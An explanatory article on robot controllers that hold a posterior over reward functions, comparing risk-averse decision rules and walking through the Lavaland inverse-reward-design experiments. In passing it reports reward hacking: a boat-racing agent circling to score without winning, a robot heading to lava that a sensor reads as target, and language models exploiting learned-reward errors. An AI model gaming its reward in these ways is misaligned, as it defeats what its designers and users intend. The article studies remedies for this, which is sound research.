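# Robots that are uncertain about their reward function: how the uncertainty is represented, how controllers use it, and what happens in navigation and arm reaching

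## What it means for a robot to be uncertain about its reward

A robot's controller is the program that turns what the robot senses into movements. In much of robotics, the controller looks for movements that score well on a reward function, a rule that gives higher numbers to better states or better whole movements. Sometimes a designer writes the reward function, and sometimes the robot learns it by watching a person. In both cases it may differ from what people want, and a controller that maximises it can then behave badly. One response is to give the robot a probability distribution over many candidate reward functions instead of a single one. The robot then also needs a decision rule, because different candidates may give the highest score to different routes.

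### The problem a controller solves

Most work on this subject models the robot's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each state after an action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The controller, also called a policy and written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Running it produces a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states and actions. A good policy collects a high total reward on average. A time limit, or a discount factor γ below 1 that shrinks later rewards, keeps the total finite.

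Writing a separate reward for every state is laborious, so designers often build the reward from features, which are measured quantities such as distance driven or time on grass. The vector φ(ξ) holds the features of a whole trajectory ξ, and a weight vector w sets how much each feature counts. The reward is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … . *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses this linear form.

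A wheeled robot in a garden must reach a charging post on the far side of a patch of moss, a kind of ground it has never encountered. It can drive 4 metres straight across the moss or take a familiar 16-metre path around it. Its reward is a weighted sum of three features: whether it arrives, the metres it drives, and the metres it drives on moss. The robot is sure of the first two weights, +12 for arriving and −0.5 per metre, so the detour earns 12 − 8 = 4. The crossing earns 12 − 2 = 10 plus four times the weight on moss, which the robot does not know. Crossing therefore earns 10 if the owner does not mind wheels on the moss (a weight of 0), 6 if the owner mildly dislikes them (−1), and −30 if the owner treasures the moss (−10).

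### Why the true reward stays open

Asking the owner to write down the right weights does not remove the uncertainty. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that people find it very hard to state precisely how strongly they prefer one thing to another, and that an MDP requires such numbers for every state and action. People also confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-run value, because a state can seem good only because it leads to other good states. A designer can test the numbers by running the robot, but only in the environments at hand. In a garden without moss, every weight on moss produces the same behaviour, so no test there can expose a wrong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the reward a designer writes, the proxy reward, as evidence about the true reward, and call inferring the true reward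 from the proxy inverse reward design.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, leaves a different kind of uncertainty because several reward functions usually fit the same actions. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir describe an expert who keeps returning to one state, from which the next step leads at random back to that state or to one of two others. A high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour. More observation does not always help. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that two reward functions can have exactly the same optimal policy, so even complete knowledge of that policy cannot distinguish them. They also point out that the robot needs a model of how people's wishes produce their actions. The usual models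 assume that people act nearly optimally, discount the future exponentially and are indifferent to risk. Psychological research contradicts all of these assumptions, and a wrong model of the person can lead the robot to infer the wrong reward.

Bayes' rule turns such partial evidence into probabilities. The robot starts with a prior P(w), its probabilities for the candidate weights before it sees anything, and combines this with the probability of the evidence D under each candidate:

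P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D).

The result is the posterior over rewards. When D is a set of demonstrations, Ramachandran and Amir model a person in state s as choosing action a with probability proportional to exp(κ Q*(s, a; w)). Here Q* is the total reward the person would collect under w by taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and κ expresses how reliably people choose well. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) still uses this likelihood. D can also consist of proxy rewards or comparisons between demonstrations, each with its own likelihood.

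In the garden, suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the three weights and then sees the owner push a barrow over a corner of the moss. If that act is six times as probable under the weight 0 as under −10, and three times as probable under −1 as under −10, the posterior probabilities of 0, −1 and −10 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But the posterior can only divide belief among the candidates in the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method cannot work well unless the prior includes something close to the true reward.

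### Lack of knowledge and chance

The robot's uncertainty about the moss is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge. Statisticians use "aleatoric" for uncertainty that comes from chance in the world. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021) note in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that most earlier work on risk-averse control dealt with chance, or with unknown dynamics, and took the reward as known.

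Suppose instead that the robot knows the owner's wishes perfectly, and that the same three outcomes depend on the ground: the wheels grip on 60% of crossings, slip and lose time on 30%, and tip the robot over on 10%. The odds for a single crossing are the same as before, but the odds for the total over a hundred crossings are different. If the ground determines each outcome separately, good and bad crossings largely cancel, and the total is about 480 with a standard deviation of about 117. If the owner's attitude is the unknown, it is the same for all hundred crossings, so the total is 1,000, 600 or −3,000, with a one in ten probability of −3,000. A robot that never learns can therefore repeat a mistaken judgement about rewards indefinitely, and the errors will not average out.

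Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, shrinks with evidence. A second barrow trip as informative as the first would move the posterior to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, whereas watching more crossings would never stop the wheels from slipping. The boundary between the two kinds depends on how one poses the problem. *JUCAL* (2026), a study of uncertainty in classification, counts measuring additional features as a way to reduce apparent randomness. A moisture sensor might do this for the slipping wheels. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object more broadly that machine-learning researchers attach several incompatible formulas to each of the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic". For robots with uncertain rewards, the plain distinction is usually enough, provided one says which quantity is unknown.

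### Rules for choosing under a posterior

R is the reward a route earns under a candidate reward function drawn from the posterior, and Rᵢ is its reward under candidate i. The main decision rules each reduce a route's rewards across the candidates to a single score.

| Rule | Score of a route | Crossing | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (risk-neutral) | E[R] | 4.8 | 4 | cross |
| Worst case (maximin) | smallest Rᵢ | −30 | 4 | detour |
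| Mean minus variance, k = 0.01 | E[R] − k·Var[R] | 3.4 | 4 | detour |
| CVaR, worst 40% | average of R over the worst 40% of probability | −3 | 4 | detour |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | largest value of (best available reward under i) − Rᵢ | 34 | 6 | detour |
| Entropic, β = 10 | −β log E[exp(−R/β)] | −8.7 | 4 | detour |

The crossing is better only on average, and by just 0.8. Its variance is 137.8, so a variance penalty with a coefficient k above 0.8/137.8, or about 0.0058, sends the robot round the moss.

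Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the outcomes in a chosen worst fraction q of the posterior. For the worst 40% of crossings that means the whole 0.1 of probability at −30 and the whole 0.3 at 6, which gives (−3 + 1.8)/0.4 = −3. Where the fraction cuts through a block of probability, as it often does when the posterior is a finite set of samples, Javed and colleagues use a formula that works for any distribution:

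CVaR = max over σ of { σ − (1/q)·E[max(0, σ − R)] }.

With σ = 6 and q = 0.4 this is 6 − 2.5 × 3.6 = −3 again. The crossing scores better on CVaR only if q exceeds about 87%, when CVaR is nearly the average. (Javed and colleagues write 0.95 for the worst 5%, while Bajgar and colleagues write 0.1 for the worst 10%.) A soft-robust objective mixes the average and CVaR, λ·E[R] + (1 − λ)·CVaR. With q at 40%, λ would have to be roughly 0.9 or more before the robot crossed. Controllers for continuous movement can optimise this mixture directly. Value at risk, an older relative of CVaR, uses only the reward at the boundary of the worst fraction. For the worst 30% of crossings that boundary is 6, so the robot would cross, even if the −30 were −30 million.

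A route's regret is how much less it earns than the best route under the same candidate reward, and minimax regret picks the route whose largest regret is smallest. Crossing has no regret if the moss is worth 10 or 6, and a regret of 4 − (−30) = 34 if the owner treasures it. The detour's regrets are 6, 2 and 0, so minimax regret picks the detour, as the worst-case rule does. Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret because it counts a low reward against a policy only when some other policy would have done better. The two rules disagree if the third value of crossing is 0 instead of −30. The worst-case robot still takes the detour, since 0 is less than 4, but the regret-minimising robot crosses, because the largest regret is now 4 for crossing and 6 for the detour. Neither rule uses the probabilities of the candidates, which is convenient when a designer can supply only ranges for the weights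 but wastes information when the robot has a good posterior.

The entropic rule does use them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derived it in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* for language models that learn from human ratings, which tend to exploit errors in the learned reward during training. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution p with another distribution Q, subject to a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far Q departs from p. The adversary minimises the average reward under Q plus this penalty. The minimising Q is proportional to p·exp(−r/β), and the resulting score is the adjusted reward −β log E[exp(−r/β)]. At β = 10, the adversary raises the probability that the owner treasures the moss from 0.1 to 0.84. The score approaches the mean as β grows and the worst case as β falls to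 zero.

For a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance σ², the adjusted reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). The posterior for the crossing is far from Gaussian, and there this formula can be too high or too low. At β = 10 it gives −2.1, while the exact score is −8.7, because the variance does not reflect that the spread lies mostly on the bad side. At β = 1 it gives −64, well below the worst outcome the robot considers possible, while the exact score is −27.7. Hahami and colleagues warn of the second error. Their paper also derives an opposite adjustment, +β log E[exp(r/β)], under which uncertainty raises the score. The caution therefore comes from the decision to guard against an adversary, not from having a posterior. In their paper, β is also the strength of the penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point. A robot planner has no such existing value, so its designer would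 have to choose one.

All the cautious rules except regret can change their choice when the same constant is added to every route's reward under one candidate. Suppose that under the third candidate the weight on arriving is 52 instead of 12. Both routes arrive, so both gain 40 points and the owner still prefers the detour by 34. The crossing now earns 10 under that candidate and the detour 44. The lowest reward under any candidate is then 6 for the crossing and 4 for the detour, so the worst-case robot drives over the moss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards are relative and that worst-case planning needs a reference point, a state or route whose reward the designer fixes across all candidates. Data may not supply one, because adding a constant to all the Q-values leaves the likelihood of a demonstration unchanged, as Bajgar and colleagues observe.

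Such shifts don't affect how the options rank by average reward, but changes of scale can. Doubling every reward under the third candidate also leaves the owner's preferences unchanged, yet it lowers the crossing's average to 1.8 and raises the detour's to 4.4. Boutilier raised this dependence on how utilities are represented as a general problem with averaging over uncertain utility functions.

Bajgar and colleagues illustrated a version of the two-route choice with a learned posterior on one small, hand-made grid. They gave a simulated robot the reward of every tile except one, and a single demonstration that fitted either route. The prior for the unknown tile's reward had a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. When the robot planned with the mean, it cut through the unknown tile, because that route's value was 8.0, against 5.2 for going round. When they used the mean minus two standard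 deviations instead, the value of cutting through fell to 2.7 and the robot went round.

Their larger comparison showed less benefit from caution. On 100 random grids of 8 by 8 tiles, with five short demonstrations each, they drew rewards from an accurate posterior and computed one policy to maximize the mean return and another to maximize CVaR, the average return over the worst tenth of the posterior. Under the true reward, the mean policy scored 75.4 and the CVaR policy 75.8, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 100. The CVaR policy raised the worst-tenth average only from 59.9 to 62.1, with standard errors above 2 on both figures. This may be partly because the prior gave every tile a mean reward of −1, so even the risk-neutral policy had little to gain from visiting tiles whose rewards were unknown.

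### What makes a risk measure coherent

Researchers in finance developed a short list of axioms for sensible risk scores before roboticists took up the question. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, by Majumdar and Pavone, applies these axioms to robots. The paper uses costs; restated for rewards, a coherent risk measure satisfies four conditions.

- A route that earns at least as much as another under every candidate scores at least as high (monotonicity).
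- Adding a certain amount to every outcome adds that amount to the score (translation invariance).
- Multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the score by it (positive homogeneity).
- The score of two uncertain rewards together is at least the sum of their separate scores, so spreading risk never counts against the robot (subadditivity, in the language of costs).

The average, the worst case and CVaR meet all four conditions. The entropic rule meets only the first two. It fails homogeneity, so expressing rewards in cents instead of dollars can change the choice unless the designer also rescales β. Value at risk fails the fourth condition.

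Mean minus variance satisfies translation invariance, since adding a constant to every outcome leaves the variance unchanged, but it fails the other three conditions. The most serious failure is of monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers over four equally likely disturbances. The first incurs costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second incurs 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its costs vary more, so the second gets the better mean-variance score when the variance has a coefficient of 1. Subtracting standard deviations instead of variance can also violate monotonicity. A route that earns 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. Subtracting two standard deviations gives it a score of −50, which is lower than the score of 0 for a route that always earns nothing.

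Every coherent risk measure is also the average reward under the worst distribution in some fixed set. For CVaR over the worst 40%, the set contains every distribution that multiplies no candidate's probability by more than 1/0.4 = 2.5. In the garden example, the worst of these distributions puts probability 0.25 on −30 and 0.75 on 6, which again averages −3. CVaR therefore protects against a posterior that is wrong by a bounded factor, which is perhaps the best reason to use it when the posterior rests on a doubtful model of people.

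Coherence concerns a single assessment, but a robot makes many in sequence. Majumdar and Pavone show that a robot applying CVaR to a plan's total cost can reject the plan at the start even though it would accept the plan from every state it could reach one step later. Applying the measure at each step, with one assessment nested inside the next, removes the inconsistency, but the nested scores are harder to interpret. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this nested approach with a posterior over unknown rewards or transitions. Regan and Boutilier raise a related objection about regret. Treating the stages separately lets the imagined adversary pick a new reward function at each one, which is too pessimistic when the owner has a single set of wishes.

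### When the mean reward is enough

A risk-neutral robot with a linear reward behaves as if it were certain of the mean weights. For any route, the average of w·φ(ξ) over the posterior equals w̄·φ(ξ), where w̄ is the average of w, because the features do not depend on which candidate is true. In the garden, the candidate weights on moss are 0, −1 and −10, and their mean is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.3. The robot therefore chooses as if each metre of moss were certain to reduce the reward by 1.3, which gives the crossing an expected reward of 12 − 2 − 4 × 1.3 = 4.8, the same figure as before.

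Ramachandran and Amir prove the general statement for MDPs. For a fixed policy π, the vector of long-run values is (I − γT)⁻¹R, where T holds the transition probabilities under π and R the reward of each state. This is linear in R, so averaging over reward functions gives the value of π under the mean reward function, and the best policy on average is the optimal policy for that mean. That policy also has the lowest expected regret, which in this case is 3.4 for crossing, against 4.2 for the detour. The proof doesn't use the features, so the result holds for rewards of any form, but the robot must then average the reward functions themselves. Averaging the parameters of several neural networks would generally give a different reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that planning in expectation ignores the uncertainty they had computed, so they used a worst-case rule instead.

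The equivalence depends on the robot committing to a policy that no later evidence about the reward can change. Suppose the robot can find out what the owner thinks of the moss before it chooses, perhaps by asking. With probability 0.9 it learns that crossing is acceptable and earns 10 or 6, and with probability 0.1 it learns otherwise and takes the detour for 4. Its average is now 6 + 1.8 + 0.4 = 8.2, compared with 4.8 for crossing without knowing, so the answer is worth up to 3.4. A robot that had replaced its posterior with the mean weight of −1.3 would assign no value to asking, because it would treat the weight as known. Even a signal that detects a treasured patch only 80% of the time, with no false alarms, is worth 2.72. Algebraically, the route now depends on which candidate is true, so the features no longer factor out of the average.

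The figure of 3.4 is also the expected regret of crossing. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty by the loss a decision-maker expects when it acts as well as its current beliefs allow, and measuring the value of new data by the expected reduction in that loss. With regret as the loss, the robot's uncertainty about the moss is 3.4, and a full answer removes all of it, which is why the two figures match. Information that cannot change the route has no value under this measure. For example, once the robot knows the owner does not treasure the moss, it gains nothing by learning whether crossing earns 10 or 6.

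Copying an expert does not teach a robot to look for such information. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) studies experts who can see something the robot cannot. An owner who knows which patches matter never stops to check, so a robot that imitates the owner will not check either. The paper's method infers a posterior over rewards, using a prior that penalizes exploratory behaviour the expert never showed, and then computes the policy that is best on average when the robot can learn as it acts. Such a robot is still risk-neutral, but it may stop at the edge of the moss to find out more.

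## A grid robot that meets terrain its designer forgot

The garden robot started with the information that moss was new to it, which a robot with an ordinary reward function lacks. If a designer never thinks of moss, the reward omits it, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and the robot drives across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way for the robot to recover the missing uncertainty from the proxy reward and a model of the environment in which the designer tested that reward. They tried this in Lavaland, a set of simulated grid maps on which a robot moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. The designer expects dirt, grass and a target to reach, but the robot later encounters lava as well.

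### From a proxy reward to a posterior

The method assumes that designers are more likely to choose a proxy reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. This assumption implies nothing about how good the proxy is in other environments.

To make this precise, let w̃ be the proxy weights and M̃ the training environment. The designer expects the robot to follow a trajectory ξ in M̃ with probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(ξ)), so that high-scoring trajectories are likely but not certain. Averaging the features over these trajectories gives φ̃, the feature counts that the proxy produces in training. Under the true weights w* this behaviour is worth w*·φ̃, and the model of the designer is

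P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

The number β expresses how good the designer is at the job. At β = 0 all proxies are equally likely, and at a very large β the designer almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over rewards:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w), with Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β w·φ̃(v)) dv.

Here v ranges over every proxy the designer could have written, and φ̃(v) describes what the robot would have done in training with proxy v.

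Z̃(w) is easy to confuse with the denominator of Bayes' rule, as a reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at first did. A sampling algorithm can ignore that denominator because it is the same for every candidate, but it can't ignore Z̃(w), which varies between candidates and can provide much of the evidence that distinguishes them.

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target, a dirt path of six steps and a shortcut of four steps, two of them on grass. Each step has a reward of −0.5, and the robot does not know whether a step on grass carries an extra weight of 0 or −1. For simplicity, suppose also that the designer can choose between only two proxies, one for each route, and chooses the dirt proxy. If the true weight on grass is −1, the total reward is −3 for the dirt path and −4 for the shortcut, so at β = 2 the designer would choose the dirt proxy with probability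 e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 0.88. If the true weight is 0, the shortcut's reward is −2 and that probability is only 0.12. Starting from equal odds, the robot becomes 88% sure that the weight is −1. The factor exp(β w·φ̃) is e⁻⁶ under both candidate weights because the dirt path touches no grass, so all the evidence comes from Z̃, which measures how well the designer could have done with other proxies.

With real-valued weights, the integral covers infinitely many proxies. Computing each proxy's term requires solving a planning problem to find what the robot would have done with that proxy. The integral also changes with every candidate w. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable.

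### Two approximations, and a formula with a missing exponential

One remedy is to replace the integral with a sum over a finite sample of proxies w₀, …, w_{N−1}. The robot solves the training map once for each sampled proxy and stores the resulting feature counts φᵢ. For each candidate w it also solves the training map with w itself as the reward, which gives the feature counts φ_w, and adds that term to the sum:

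Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w·φᵢ).

This form of the formula is from Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which includes a later account of the study. The formula differs in the preprint, where the first term is w·φ_w without an exponential, and in the conference paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which has exp(w·φ_w) without the β.

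Only the thesis version fits the definition of Z̃. In the example above, with grass at −1, the preprint's first term would be −3 and the rest of the sum about 0.003, making both the constant and the likelihood negative. The conference version omits β from the first term, which causes a subtler problem. Adding a fixed vector φ₀ to all the training features should not change the posterior, because the factor exp(β w·φ₀) appears in both the numerator and the constant and cancels. Without the β in the first term, the factor cancels only when β is 1. These are probably typesetting errors, but an implementation should use the thesis version.

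The extra term improved results in practice. Hadfield-Menell suggests this is because the largest term in a sum of exponentials often accounts for most of the sum, and φ_w is by definition the behaviour with the highest reward under w. The term also keeps the ratio exp(β w·φ̃)/Ẑ(w) from exceeding 1, since no behaviour has a higher reward under w than φ_w. Without the term, if the sampled proxies all produced behaviour with low reward under some candidate, that candidate would look far too likely.

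The other approximation integrates over trajectories instead of proxies. It sets Z(w) = (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β, which turns the likelihood into

[ exp(w·φ̃) / ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ ]^β.

The expression in brackets is the probability that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assigns to a demonstration with feature counts φ̃. Raising it to the power β is the same as observing β such demonstrations. The robot therefore solves the training map with the proxy and treats the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations by the designer. The more reliable the designer, the larger β is. On the two-route map, the odds in favour of −1 are (e¹)² = e², which again gives a probability of 0.88. The two results agree exactly because that example is symmetric.

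The approximation shows that the method uses only the behaviour a proxy produces in training. Two proxies that produce the same behaviour there carry the same information, even if their numbers differ. The designer also does not have to steer the robot through a demonstration, which can be hard for a machine with many joints.

### Why the weight on lava stays open

If no training map contains lava, the lava count is zero in φ̃ and in the feature counts of every alternative. The weight on lava multiplies zero in every term of the posterior, so the robot's belief about lava stays the same as before training, assuming that the prior treats lava separately from the other terrains.

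On a test map, the robot can reach the target in four steps, one of them on lava, or in seven steps on dirt. Suppose lava has three equally likely weights, −5, 0 and 5. Crossing the lava then earns −7, −2 or 3, and the detour earns −3.5. A robot that takes the proxy literally crosses, and so does one that plans with the average of the posterior, because both give lava a weight of 0. The worst-case robot takes the detour, because crossing could earn −7.

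In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell granted that under a symmetric prior, unknown ground could equally well be a magic carpet that carries the robot straight to the gold. He defended risk aversion as a stand-in for the belief that unforeseen things are more often disastrous than wonderful, which the Gaussian prior does not express. The host, Daniel Filan, noted that heavier tails would help only if they were heavier on the bad side.

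A lopsided prior could also make the robot avoid lava without the cautious rule. If the three weights for lava were −7, −2 and 3, crossing would average −4 and the risk-neutral robot would take the detour too. The prior therefore matters when interpreting the evidence from Lavaland. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what to do about the prior over true rewards, and the published version gives no general answer.

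Filan also objected that lava is a poor example of a mistaken reward, since a robot that melts has misjudged what its actions will cause. The example works if the robot survives the crossing but comes out too hot for people to touch.

### Four versions of the experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues generated maps at random, favouring layouts in which neighbouring cells have the same terrain. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, so the ratio of dirt to grass was unchanged. Under the true reward, the robot should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava.

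In the side-effect version, the robot has one indicator for each terrain, including lava. As in the example above, it can detect that a cell is lava but has no evidence about lava's reward.

The reward-hacking version has two sensors, each with its own indicators for dirt, grass and target. Reward hacking is the exploitation of a flaw in a reward function. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) connects reward hacking with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper lists inverse reward design among the remedies. Hadfield-Menell describes a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded the score. The boat learned to circle the wrong way and collect points without winning the race.

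In Lavaland the two sensors always agree during training. On the test map, a lava cell reads as target on one sensor and as grass on the other, and the proxy uses only the sensor that reads target. A robot that takes the proxy literally drives to the lava if it is nearer than the real target. The posterior does not favour one sensor over the other, because training determines only the sum of the two weights on "target". If that sum is 10, the split may be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 25 and −15. A cell that both sensors label as target earns 10 under every split. The target reading on a lava cell contributes 10, 0 or 25 under these three splits, and could be negative under others. The cautious robot therefore prefers the target on which the sensors agree.

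The remaining two versions have no lava indicator. The robot instead observes 50 numbers in each cell, drawn from a Gaussian whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. The designer intends rewards of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava exists. In the raw-observation version, the experimenters took 1,000 samples of the three known terrains and fitted a linear function from the 50 numbers to those rewards. In the classifier version, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned the rewards to the labels.

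A robot without a lava indicator can still detect that it lacks evidence about a new terrain. The average readings of three terrains only loosely constrain the 50 weights, so many weight vectors produce the same behaviour in training but assign very different rewards to a cell whose readings follow a new pattern. Some of these weight vectors penalise lava even though no single feature represents it.

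### Worst case by route and by step

The posterior takes the form of a set of sampled weight vectors {wᵢ}, and Hadfield-Menell describes two ways to plan for the worst of them. The per-trajectory rule looks for the route whose total reward is highest under the sample that is least favourable to that route:

maximise over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

The per-step rule takes the minimum separately in each state s_t along the way:

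maximise over ξ: Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(s_t).

Ordinary MDP algorithms can handle the per-step rule because it gives each state its own pessimistic reward. The per-trajectory rule cannot be split into rewards for single states, so it needs another method, such as linear programming.

In principle the per-trajectory rule is better, because Regan and Boutilier's objection to treating stages separately applies to the per-step rule. Suppose a route crosses one cell that only the first sensor labels as target and another that only the second sensor does. One candidate reward function gives the first sensor's label a weight of 10 and the second's a weight of 0, and the other candidate reverses these weights. The route earns 10 from the two cells under either candidate, but the per-step rule gives them a total of 0 because it takes the lower value at each cell.

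The per-step rule nevertheless kept the robot out of the lava much more often, and the choice between the two rules had a larger effect than anything else in the comparison of planners. Hadfield-Menell hypothesizes that the small sample caused the difference. For example, suppose the robot can reach the target by crossing either three cells of dirt and one of lava, or eight cells of dirt, and has drawn only two samples, A and B.

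| Sample | Dirt, per cell | Lava, per cell | Route over lava | Route over dirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −20 | −23 | −8 |
| B | −3 | 0 | −9 | −24 |
| Worst total for the route | | | −23 | −24 |
| Sum of the worst per step | −3 | −20 | −29 | −24 |

Under the per-trajectory rule, the robot drives over the lava because the dirt route has the lower minimum. That minimum comes from B, which penalizes dirt heavily but not lava. If the robot had drawn a sample that penalized both heavily, the lava route would have scored −29 and the robot would have taken the dirt route. The per-step rule in effect constructs such a sample by combining A's penalty for lava with B's penalty for dirt.

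Such gaps are common in small samples. If one weight vector in ten is harsh on dirt and, independently, one in ten is harsh on lava, a sample of 20 will contain both kinds about 77% of the time, but will contain at least one vector that is harsh on both only about 18% of the time. More terrain types widen the difference. The advantage of the per-step rule should shrink as the robot draws more samples, so it is evidence about approximate inference and not a general argument for that rule.

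The meaning of "worst case" also depends on the number of samples. Hadfield-Menell notes that the minimum over a set of samples tends to fall near a low percentile of the posterior, which makes the rule a rough version of value at risk. For a fixed route and 20 samples, the minimum is on average near the 5th percentile. Drawing 1,000 samples would approximate the posterior better, but it would also make the robot more cautious.

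### Choosing a reference point

Adding a constant to one candidate reward function made the worst-case garden robot cross the moss. A feature's zero point is usually arbitrary, and moving it can have the same effect because it adds a different constant under each candidate. Hadfield-Menell said in the AXRP interview that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed", and that it took a long time to find out why. Arbitrary constants in the sampled rewards had determined which sample counted as the worst.

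The thesis uses two actions, with features φ₁ and φ₂, to explain the problem. If φ₂ is subtracted from both, the second action has features of zero and earns zero under every candidate, so the worst-case robot will choose it unless the first action earns more under every candidate. If φ₁ is subtracted instead, the robot will choose the first action unless the second earns more under every candidate. In a numerical example, φ₁ = (2, 1), φ₂ = (1, 2), and the two equally likely candidates are (3, 1) and (1, 2).

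| Features | Rewards of action 1 | Rewards of action 2 | Worst-case choice | Choice by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 7 and 4 | 5 and 5 | action 2 | action 1 |
| φ₂ subtracted | 2 and −1 | 0 and 0 | action 2 | action 1 |
| φ₁ subtracted | 0 and 0 | −2 and 1 | action 1 | action 1 |

In every row, the two candidates disagree about which action is better, and by the same amounts, but the worst-case choice changes. Each sampled weight vector represents a family of vectors that agree on every comparison in training but differ in the absolute level of reward. A perfect inference algorithm would include all the levels evenly, so they would cancel, but a sampling algorithm moves among them at random.

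To fix this, the robot subtracts a separate constant cᵢ from each sample's rewards, so that some reference behaviour has the same value under every sample. It then maximises minᵢ (wᵢ·φ(ξ) − cᵢ). Hadfield-Menell compared three choices of cᵢ.

- With the initial state as reference, the starting cell has value zero under every sample. When the samples disagree about everything around the robot, it tends to stay put.
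- With the training feature counts as reference, cᵢ = wᵢ·φ̃. The robot falls back on reproducing the mixture of terrain that it would have driven over in training.
- With the other trajectories as reference, cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ. The adjusted reward is then the log probability of the route under wᵢ, which is high when the route compares well with the alternatives. If one route is far better than the rest under wᵢ, then cᵢ is close to the reward of that route, and the rule comes near to minimax regret.

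The training feature counts worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell says this is because the training and test maps were similar. Lava is rare, so the robot can usually find a route like the ones from training. A robot sent somewhere quite different might do better to stop. The designer has to choose the reference point in advance, because it determines what the robot does when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that if you want a robot to behave differently when it does not know what to do, "you have to say what to do in that case."

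### What the robots did

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of test runs in which the robot touched lava. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that combined inverse reward design and worst-case planning, one for each approximation of the constant. Their bar charts have no printed values, and the axes stop at 40% for the versions with terrain indicators and at 80% for the 50-dimensional versions. A reviewer asked what the error bars denote, but the published caption does not explain them.

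With terrain indicators, the robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than the literal robot in both the side-effect and reward-hacking versions. Results were similar with raw observations. The classifier version was considerably harder for every robot. A classifier with three labels has to call lava dirt, grass or target, and one cell wrongly labelled as target is enough to attract a literal robot. If a map had five lava cells and each were given one of the three labels at random, the chance of at least one false target would be 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%. Inference was also harder because the designer's model of behaviour used the classified terrain, while the robot was looking for a reward linear in the 50 numbers. The robot had to find weights that reproduced the behaviour before it could discover which of them were uncertain.

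The comparison supports the claim that the posterior and the planner together avoid unfamiliar ground. It does not show how much each contributes, because no robot planned with the posterior's average. The measure also ignores whether the robot reached the target and how long it took, so a robot that never moved would count as avoiding lava. The experimenters chose their planner in an initial comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, so some of its success there may come from that selection. The 50-dimensional versions played no part in that choice and are a fairer test, which makes the good result on raw observations the most persuasive of the four.

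### Limits of the method

Worst-case planning avoids unknown benefits as readily as unknown dangers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold that the designer never thought to reward. In the example with seven steps of dirt, if the unknown ground is worth +5, the robot loses 6.5 points by going round. It would do so even if the bad weight had a probability of one in a hundred, as long as that weight appeared in the sample. As Hadfield-Menell pointed out to AXRP, some other methods for limiting side effects penalise the robot for changes it cannot reverse, so they would steer it away from lava only if crossing had irreversible consequences. Inverse reward design gives the robot a reason to avoid any ground that the designer left out, even if it is harmless. In the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say they expect the real solution to be asking the designer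 follow-up questions.

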